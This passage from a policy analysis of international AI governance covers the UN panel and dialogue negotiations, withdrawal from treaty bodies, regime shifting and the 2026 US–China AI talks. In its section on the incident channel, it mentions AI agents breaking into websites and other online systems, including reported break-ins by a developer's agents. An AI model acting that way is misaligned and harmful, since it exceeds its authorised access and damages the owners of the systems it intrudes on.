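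### Negotiating the UN panel and dialogue

The evidence on AI comes from bodies that advise, discuss and test, and are weaker than the Inspectorate. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue are the best documented, because the UN published successive drafts. The UN's official timetable, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, begins with a consultation on 17 January 2025, followed by a first draft on 19 March and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July. The General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August.

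The starting point was the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which collected ideas from the first consultations. The table compares it with the UN General Assembly's 4 June draft and its final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Subject | February paper | June draft | Final text, August |
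|---|---|---|---|
| What the panel assesses | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts | As in June |
| Warning and research | Horizon scanning, early warnings, targeted research on capacity gaps | Synthesis of existing research | As in June |
| Main report | At least one assessment a year | One a year, "non-prescriptive" | As in June |
| Updates to the Assembly | None specified | One a year | Up to two a year |
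| Conflicts of interest | No disclosure rule | Encourages candidates to disclose | Requires disclosure |
| Help for developing countries | Capacity-building programmes, support for taking part | "Capacity gaps" as a topic, travel support | Adds access to applications, high-performance computing and open models |
| Military AI | No exclusion | Notes that the Global Digital Compact is non-military | Limits the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI |

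The panel's scientific task shrank between March and June. The first draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce quotes in its comments (ICC, 2025), covered capabilities and asked for "timely and adaptive outputs", but both were gone by June. The narrower text is defensible because the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel, asked for assessments of impact, risk and opportunity and did not mention capabilities. The UN's climate panel also reviews existing research and avoids prescribing policy. However, AI changes faster than climate science, so a yearly review of published work may describe models that developers have already replaced.

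Control over appointments also changed. The May plan was for an independent committee, with ten members elected by governments and ten chosen by the Secretary-General, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* from CADE, a civil society project on digital governance. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the June draft instead had the Secretary-General recommend all forty panel members to the Assembly. The June draft also dropped a special Assembly plenary on AI and postponed the first dialogue from 2025 to 2026.

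Neither developing countries nor civil society liked the result. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organization Global Partners Digital, reports that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said they could not support the June draft. They wanted institutions that would help developing countries shape their own AI policies, and they put governments first. Global Partners Digital wanted a larger role for participants other than governments and objected that the military exclusion could leave out many systems with both civilian and military uses.

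The bloc did better. The final text refers to "balanced geographic representation", allows at most two panel members of one nationality or affiliation, and covers computing power in detail. Negotiators did not restore the independent committee, and they made the military exclusion firmer. The drafts do not record who asked for each change, so the link to the bloc's refusal is an inference, though a fairly good one. The bloc's leverage also differed from that of the United States in Voeten's model. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and if the sponsors wanted consensus, a large group could hold up the text even if it had no alternative to the Assembly.

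The Secretary-General must support the two bodies from existing resources, and the dialogue meets for up to two days a year. The Assembly may reconsider both bodies' terms at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

### What the Geneva meeting produced

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk! puts attendance at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts it at more than 3,000 participants and 163 country delegations.

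The Global Dialogue's main product was a summary by its two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence". Participants broadly agreed that AI could help development if countries build the capacity to use it, that gaps in computing power and skills persist, that human rights and the protection of children matter throughout, and that nobody can govern AI alone. A government could accept all four points without changing how it treats AI training runs.

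The national statements show less agreement. EJIL: Talk! finds no reference to human rights in those of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law. It also finds that the statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. In its view, access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

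The scientific panel's first report was blunter than its mandate might suggest. It warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The panel had lost its explicit task of giving early warnings, but the resolution did not prohibit them. Xinhua notes that the forty experts wrote the report in three months, so a panel with a narrow mandate can still work quickly.

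### From safety to action to impact

The AI summits began outside the UN and changed more visibly. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals.

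France called its meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The Paris statement dealt mainly with access, sustainability and work, and mentioned safety in a list of qualities AI should have. Britain and the United States did not sign it. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 under the headings of people, planet and progress, with "Safe and trusted AI" as one of its seven working groups.

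This looks like the quick adjustment that Lipscy expects where institutions compete. A simpler explanation is that each host chose the title and most of the agenda, so nobody needed to threaten to leave. Safety work also continued. The scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley came out as the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN panel.

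The safety institutes and their international network changed their names over a similar period. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By December the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

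The order of events suggests that the network followed its two leading members. Both had a good alternative to the network because they could test models at home, and the network had no treaty to amend. But no member publicly threatened to leave before the name changed, and the other members may have preferred a technical name. The new name also fits the institutes' earlier work fairly well, so it is weak evidence that they now test for fewer dangers.

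### Who defends the changes

The same negotiation can widen participation and weaken safety content, so the two are easy to confuse. A panel could have been geographically balanced and still kept its early warnings, or been a small club of rich countries and dropped them.

Developing countries and UN officials defend wider participation. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran Co-Chair, said the first dialogue showed that an inclusive platform "can make a difference" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel, argued in Geneva that countries of the Global South lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, according to Xinhua. If he is right, training auditors there would improve safety as well as fairness, because more governments could check developers' claims.

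However, priorities compete for time in a forum that meets for two days a year. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a reprint of the organizers' press release, describes more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Giving governments more control over the agenda may therefore give safety a lower priority, even if no government opposes it.

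Officials have defended the changes to safety content on different grounds. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the renamed American institute as a way to support innovation and guard against burdensome foreign regulation, an argument that could justify weaker rules. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, defended focusing his institute on serious dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. His argument could justify stricter tests for the worst risks. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian Co-Chair in Geneva, called the risks "very real" but said that governments should not stop innovation.

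At least one frontier developer has criticized the lost content. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about the risks of powerful systems. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, addressed the military exclusion at the Geneva meeting, saying that AI crosses the line between civilian and military use because the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield.

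Governments can return to these questions at the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The resolution instructs the dialogue's Co-Chairs to seek "common understandings" among states about priorities, which will feed into the Assembly's later review. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the Co-Chairs to use the scientific panel's work to guide the consultations. That would bring the panel's warning about safeguards into a negotiation in which governments have made capacity-building their first priority.

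## Refusing to join, and leaving

A government that expects little from negotiation can refuse to join a safety body, sign the treaty without ratifying it, withdraw formally, or remain a member while withholding money or data. These choices affect the other members differently, although headlines tend to call them all "leaving".

### Four ways to keep away

Suppose that Country A, home to two frontier developers, would pay a quarter of the Inspectorate's budget.

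| What Country A does | Information | Budget | Other members' compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never joins | Only what it volunteers | Members plan without its money | Weaker from the start if their developers compete with A's |
| Signs, does not ratify | May cooperate, but need not admit inspectors | May contribute voluntarily | Members may wait for A to ratify |
| Withdraws | Inspections stop when the notice period ends | Dues usually continue until then | Members watch how A fares outside |
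| Stays but withholds | Reports with gaps that others may miss | Falls at once | Members see A break rules and keep its vote |

A state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to carry the treaty out. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. The United States has still helped pay for the treaty's monitoring network and hosts some of its stations, which provide data to other governments. But the treaty cannot enter into force until the United States and several other countries ratify it. An AI treaty that required ratification by every country with frontier developers would let any one of them delay it in the same way.

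Non-members can also influence an organization. The political scientist Felicity Vabulas told Khan (2025), in *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*, that powerful outsiders attend meetings as observers and direct funds to projects they like. The United States never ratified the statute of the International Criminal Court, but it worked with the court as an observer under President Obama and later imposed sanctions on individuals there.

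A member that stays but withholds money or information can do more harm than one that leaves. Vabulas put American arrears to the United Nations at $1.5 billion in December 2025, and the United States kept its seat on the Security Council. If Country A stays in the Inspectorate but files incomplete reports, the other members may believe they have a full picture, and Country A can still vote against closer checks. If it left, everyone would know that nobody was inspecting its data centres.

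### Who withdraws, and why

Formal withdrawals are the best documented of the four. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) summarize a dataset they built mainly from news reports. It covers treaty-based organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organizations. About a fifth were suspensions, which the other members impose. The remaining 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. That rate has not risen, although the number of organizations has grown.

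Three factors made withdrawal more likely:

- The government was dissatisfied, for example with an organization's policies, its leaders or its own share of the costs.
- Its preferences had moved away from those of the other members. Vabulas says that they measured this mainly by how countries vote at the UN.
- Its power was declining. Such a state has more leverage today than it will have later, whereas a rising state can afford to wait.

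Nationalism and populism did not systematically predict withdrawal, since many nationalist and populist governments never leave any organization. An organization's authority did not predict withdrawal either, as states were no more likely to leave bodies with tough enforcement than weak ones.

Other researchers dispute both negative findings. Seung-Whan Choi concluded in 2022 that nationalism is an important driver of withdrawal. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites one pair of scholars who found more withdrawals from bodies with higher authority and another pair who found no relationship. The disagreement over authority matters more for an AI inspectorate, because if authority does drive states away, a body that licensed training runs would lose members faster than one that published reports.

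The count's definition of an organization also leaves out informal groups, such as the G7, and treaties without a permanent headquarters, according to Good Authority. So a government that quit the present network of AI testing institutes would probably not appear in the data.

### Leaving as a way to renegotiate

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) treats most withdrawals as a form of bargaining. A government first tries votes, arguments and backroom deals, and threatens to leave if these fail. In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union over postal charges that he thought favoured China. The union's members agreed to lower costs for the United States, and he dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

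On this view, we would expect most threats to leave to go unfulfilled, and most do. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share at about 90 per cent, though Vabulas gave 80 per cent in her interview. Of the states that do leave, 40 per cent later return according to the 2024 study, and about half according to the 2026 brief.

States that leave an international organization mostly suffer damage to their reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, found that withdrawal is associated with worse ratings for political risk, fewer new treaty partners and a lower chance of election to the Security Council. The last of these does not affect the United States or China, which have permanent seats. Material losses were limited on average, partly because states choose to leave organizations where they have little to lose. The finding would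 therefore be a poor guide to the losses from leaving a body that controlled access to advanced chips.

### What happens to the body left behind

The 2024 study followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. On average, withdrawals did not make death more likely, even when several members left at once, but the departure of a founding member did. The estimated risk of death in the year after a founder left was roughly five times the usual risk, with an uncertainty range of about 1.4 to 20 times. Founders sometimes leave because an organization is already failing, so part of this association may not be causal.

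The departure of an economically powerful member was associated with an organization's survival. Of the 51 organizations that lost such a member, only five later died. The estimate is extreme, probably because no organization died in the year after such a departure, so it is weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members may unite or reform, or that the departed member may return.

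The UN Industrial Development Organization cut staff and restructured after American withdrawal in 1996 took away a quarter of its budget. Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark pledged extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more states, including Denmark, had left by 2017. They may have followed Britain's lead or simply shared its complaints.

The International Bauxite Association is a more worrying precedent for AI. Australia, which produced 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991, and the association later dissolved. When a member leaves, an organization can replace the lost dues more easily than the member's share of the activity the organization manages.

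One country's departure could lead others to leave. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Inspectorate's members host 80 per cent of the world's frontier computing, with 40 per cent in Country A, 15 per cent in Country B, 10 per cent in Country C and 15 per cent in the other members. Country B will accept inspections only while the rules cover at least half of the world's frontier computing, and Country C only while they cover at least 30 per cent. If Country A leaves, coverage falls to 40 per cent, so Country B leaves. Coverage then falls to 25 per cent, so Country C leaves too, and coverage drops to 15 per cent. If Country B had required only 35 per cent coverage, no other country would have followed Country A. If Country A never joins, Countries B and C don't join either, for the same reason.

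A difficult exit can also deter other members from leaving. Britain's departure from the European Union was difficult, and it increased popular support for integration in other member states. A government that saw Country A lose chip imports after leaving might well decide to stay.

### The whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and states that disliked it responded in different ways. Canada left that year. Norway remained a member but lodged a formal objection, which exempted it from the ban. Iceland left in 1992 and returned in 2002. Japan stayed for decades, pressed for reform, and hunted in the Antarctic under an exemption for scientific research.

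In April 1992 Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands signed the agreement that created the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO). The Independent's *Whalers unite* called it a rival body, set up to protest the IWC's conservationist policies. NAMMCO describes its purpose as the management and conservation of all the region's whales, dolphins, seals and walruses, many of which no such agreement had covered before. Both accounts are plausible, since the founders could have objected to the IWC's policies and also wanted to manage species that earlier agreements had left out.

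At the IWC's meeting that summer, Norway cast the only vote against a compromise on monitoring future catches, while eleven countries abstained. The Los Angeles Times (1992) warned that the new bloc, NAMMCO, might erode the IWC's leading position. NAMMCO did not replace the IWC. It still has its four original members, while the IWC had 88 in 2024. Norway belongs to both, so a state can found a rival body without leaving the existing one.

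Japan's final attempt to reform the International Whaling Commission (IWC) failed in September 2018, and in December it gave notice that it would leave. Japan (2020) told the IWC's Scientific Committee that withdrawal would take effect on 30 June 2019 and that it would start whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, because a non-member could not use the research exemption. Some experts thought this suited Tokyo because it saved money while the government kept a tough pro-whaling stance, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC*.

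The two sides stayed in contact after Japan left the International Whaling Commission (IWC). In *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling*, the Australian Government (2018) said it was "extremely disappointed" but still called the IWC the pre-eminent body for managing whales. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says Japan takes part as an observer.

A country that left an AI body could likewise go on sharing test results after it stopped accepting licences. It might also give up something that only members enjoy, as Japan did. But its exit would affect other countries very differently, because a model trained in one country's data centres can be in use all over the world within days of release, whereas whaling in Japanese waters poses no danger to people in Australia. The IWC also kept most of its work after Japan left, but an AI inspectorate would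 have little to inspect without the countries that host frontier developers.

### North Korea and the three-month rule

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. It does not need anyone's agreement that they are serious enough.

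North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993, IAEA inspectors asked to visit two undeclared sites after finding that their measurements did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Up to this point, North Korea appears to have used the threat of withdrawal to bargain.

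The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions.

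A notice rule helps an AI body only if the period is long compared with the activity it regulates. A large training run can take about three months. Under an NPT-style rule, Country A could give notice on the day it started an unapproved run and be free of the treaty by the time the model was ready. A government that could stop and restart the clock, as North Korea claimed it could, would need even less time. (Designers could write the clause differently.)

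The timing of a withdrawal can also be a sign that a state has something to hide. North Korea first gave notice just after inspectors asked an awkward question. Vabulas observes that governments that complete their withdrawal from the International Criminal Court are often trying to escape accountability. If Country A gave notice a week after inspectors asked to see a particular data centre, the other members would have good reason to worry about that data centre.

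States that leave also keep what they gained as members. North Korea kept its reactor, its spent fuel and its trained scientists, and a country that left an AI body would keep its chips and everything it had learned about other members' tests.

What happened to North Korea afterwards is a weaker guide, because the country was poor and isolated, and no permanent member of the Security Council vetoed the 2006 sanctions. The United States and China are permanent members and could veto sanctions against themselves.

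### The American record

Since 2025 the United States has mostly refused to join international AI initiatives rather than left them, because there has been no global regulator to leave. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it declined to sign a non-binding statement. Vice-President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Emmanuel Macron, the host, argued that AI needed rules to move forward.

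In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay the only other country opposed. When a decision needs only a majority, a powerful state can withhold its support but cannot block the decision.

Washington has also been leaving organizations, though not because of AI. In February 2025 an executive order told the secretary of state to review American membership of all intergovernmental organizations, as IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations* recounts. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 then listed 66 bodies to leave. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, only a handful are formal intergovernmental organizations, out of about 90 to which the United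 States belongs. Some of the others, such as the UN University, have no member states, so there is no membership to give up. (The UN University published their brief, so it has an interest in the subject.)

None of the 66 has AI as its main task, though a few deal with it in passing. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, has issued statements on AI and human rights, and the UN System Chief Executives Board coordinates UN agencies' work on AI. The list also includes the renewable energy agency IRENA, which the United States had resisted and then joined. The OECD, whose members agreed on AI principles in 2019, is not on the list.

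The departure closest to AI rule-making is the US withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. UNESCO's members adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, when the United States was not a member. It rejoined in 2023, partly to stop China from gaining influence over global standards in its absence. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. Its stated reasons concerned UNESCO's social agenda and the admission of Palestine, not AI.

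Xi Jinping promoted China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. Trump had already flown home, Dawn reported. At the next summit, in Shenzhen, Trump said on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He added that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi replied by calling for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control.

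Trump had given a more competitive reason in September, after a summit where the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him claiming a lead over China of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He said that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

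A limit on both countries would also slow China, and might even preserve the American lead, but only if inspectors can detect cheating. If they can't, the country that obeys the limit falls behind, and Trump's suspicion is reasonable. On the bargaining account, a state should negotiate now if its advantage is about to shrink and wait if its advantage is growing. Refusal therefore makes more sense if Washington expects its lead to last.

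The refusal also doesn't look much like a bid for better terms. In the postal dispute, Trump named a change he wanted, and other governments could decide whether to make it. Washington has objected to global regulation of AI as such and has not said what kind of body it would join, so other governments have no particular concession to offer.

Other governments can still go ahead without a state that leaves or refuses to join. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States announced it was leaving, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that its absence may have made agreement easier. Governments could also write AI safety rules without the United States, but those rules would not bind American developers at home.

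## Taking the issue to another existing forum

A government can keep its seat in a safety body and take a disputed issue to another forum. In this tactic, called regime shifting, the government usually finds a forum with a friendlier mandate or membership, helps write a text there, and then uses that text to reinterpret the original body's rules or press for changes in them. The best-known example concerns patents on medicines.

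### Patents after TRIPS

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) took effect in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened. It requires WTO members to grant patents in every field of technology, including medicines, which many developing countries had refused to patent. The patents must last at least 20 years from filing, and a member that breaks the rules can face trade sanctions.

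TRIPS itself resulted from a forum shift. Governments had previously discussed patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries had the votes to resist stricter ones. The United States and its allies moved the subject into trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter rules.

Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) describes how developing states, with support from campaigners, took their objections to bodies that dealt with health, biodiversity, crop genes and human rights. The World Health Organization suited them because its mandate is health, each member has one vote, and governments mostly send health officials instead of trade negotiators.

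These bodies then produced texts. In 1999 the World Health Assembly urged governments to put public health first in their medicines policies. In 2000 a UN sub-commission of human rights experts pointed to conflicts between TRIPS and human rights such as the rights to health and food. A 2001 treaty on crop genes created a shared pool of seeds and limited the intellectual property rights that recipients could claim over them.

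Helfer calls such texts "counterregime norms", meaning rules or non-binding standards that states write to challenge those of another institution. None of this amended TRIPS, but developing countries took their arguments back to the WTO, whose ministers declared in Doha in November 2001 that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health. The declaration confirmed that a government could license a local company to make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent.

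Regime shifting probably wasn't the only cause. Earlier that year, drug companies had dropped an unpopular lawsuit against South Africa's medicines law. After the anthrax attacks that autumn, American officials threatened to override a patent on an antibiotic, which made it awkward to deny poorer countries the same right.

According to Helfer, a powerful state may also let others discuss an issue in a forum unlikely to produce anything consequential, because the discussion relieves pressure for change elsewhere. A government that dislikes AI inspections could therefore welcome a yearly debate about them.

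### The counter-move

Richer states responded to the Doha declaration by seeking stronger intellectual property protection elsewhere. In 2003 and 2004 the United States signed trade agreements with Chile, Singapore, Morocco and Central American countries that require more protection than TRIPS does. Several of them bar regulators, for at least five years, from relying on the original manufacturer's test data to approve a generic drug, which can delay a cheap copy even where no patent applies. A small country negotiating alone with the United States could not count on the votes that had helped it at the World Health Assembly.

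Under TRIPS's most-favoured-nation rule, a member that gives one country's inventors better protection must give the same protection to inventors from every other member. So when a country accepted American terms, Swiss and Japanese drug companies benefited too.

Deals among small groups of states did less well. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which a group of mostly rich countries negotiated outside the WTO, failed after the European Parliament rejected it in 2012. The Trans-Pacific Partnership contained strict rules on medicines, but the other eleven members suspended many of them after the United States withdrew in 2017.

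Developing countries gained a firmer legal defence for overriding patents. They also won a procedure for exporting generic drugs to countries that cannot make their own, but only one programme, which shipped drugs from Canada to Rwanda, used it in its first decade. Richer states kept TRIPS largely intact and obtained stricter rules from the partners that signed bilateral agreements. Neither side recovered full control of the patent rules, and a country could have a right under the Doha declaration that its bilateral agreement made harder to use.

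### Shopping for a ruling

Forum shopping, by contrast, leaves the rules as they are. The political scientist Marc Busch studied it in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007). Members of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) could take many complaints about one another to either a NAFTA panel or the WTO.

We might expect a government to choose whichever forum is more likely to rule in its favour. Busch argues that it also thinks about precedent. A ruling is more valuable if the government can use it against other trading partners, and less valuable if they can use it in return. Mexico took its complaint about American restrictions on imported brooms to NAFTA, so the precedent stayed within North America. The United States took its complaint about Canada's protection of its magazines to the WTO, where a win could help it against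 similar policies elsewhere. (NAFTA also had an exemption for cultural industries, so precedent may not be the whole explanation.)

For the same reason, Country A might not take a case to the WTO when the Inspectorate blocks its training run. If Country A won a ruling that safety did not justify restricting trade, other governments could cite it against Country A's own export controls on chips. Country A might do better to go to a regional tribunal or not bring a case.

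### What states gain by moving AI around

AI has no equivalent of TRIPS, so a government that moves the issue to another forum today is usually competing to write the first widely accepted rules rather than escaping old ones. The choice of forum still affects who can influence the rules and what happens to them once they are written.

| Forum | What a government gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
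| UN | Near-universal membership, and a vote for every state | Speed, and often precision |
| G7 | Quick agreement among rich democracies | The participation of China and most other countries |
| OECD | Expert staff and definitions that legislators can copy | A claim to speak for poorer countries |
| Technical standards bodies | Detailed texts that regulators and buyers can adopt | Open political debate, and influence if it cannot send engineers |
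| Bilateral talks | Secrecy, and control over the agenda | The support of everyone outside the room |

Texts adopted by the OECD can spread to governments outside it, which had no vote on them. OECD members adopted principles for AI in May 2019, and within weeks the G20, which includes non-members China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act uses a very similar one.

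Standards bodies offer a more direct way to pressure a regulator. A WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Suppose Country A's developers persuaded the International Organization for Standardization to publish a standard for self-testing. Country A could then argue that the Inspectorate's members should accept self-tests in place of visits. However, the agreement covers goods, so the argument would work better for a robot than for a model that users access over the internet.

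States often use several forums at once. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that the United States and China signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill. Michael Kratsios also met China's science minister on the sidelines, shortly before the two countries held their own talks on AI safety.

### The US–China channel

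The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no major substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years passed without another. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume official talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement.

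In talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders' summit in Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The two governments' accounts of that summit, and of the next one in Shenzhen, agree only in part.

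| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
| Main point on AI in Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | Closer communication on safety risks, with AI always under human control |

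ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the September statements, which are nearly identical apart from the first two differences in the table. The dispute over the new term is more revealing. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced agreement on the term, but China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If the two governments can describe an agreement about a word so differently, we should be careful with either side's account of an unwritten agreement.

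Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He thinks several things have to happen before a warning can get through:

1. Each government requires its major developers to report serious incidents at home.
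2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Each assigns technical staff who can send, receive and interpret the notices.

Even a good channel between the two governments can fail if a company hides an incident, and companies in both countries have reason to hide them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". OpenAI has disclosed several break-ins by its agents, but a developer might be more reluctant to disclose incidents if it expected the information to reach a rival government.

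In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A few days later, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

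### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. Trump said that both leaders favoured safety measures "at least on a minimal basis", as translated from iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Asked what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions.

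Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, after returning to the United States. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's defences that automatically shoot down an incoming drone would break the first, broader commitment but probably not the second.

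No written statement issued after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their published accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but for now the evidence for it is Bessent's description and Xi's more general call for human control.

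AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview does not mention the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give them another chance to settle how the channel works.

### Why only two countries?

The United States and China might prefer bilateral talks to avoid a wider body, in which other states would have votes. They might also need bilateral talks because some problems can be settled only between the two of them.

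American policy fits the avoidance explanation fairly well. The United States voted against the UN scientific panel's members in February 2026, three months before it agreed to the dialogue with China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation again during the Shenzhen summit. The explanation fits China less well, because China supports the UN's role in AI and has proposed a wider organization of its own.

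The timing of the September agreement does not show that it was a response to calls for global rules. It came two days after the Security Council's session on AI, but Trump and Xi had agreed to talks in May, and Bessent had proposed the alert system three days before the session. Timing also weakens a Chinese version of the avoidance argument. Chinese commentators claim that Washington sought the talks because it feared China's influence after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries on 17 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Those partnerships may have made the talks more urgent, but they cannot explain a decision made in May.

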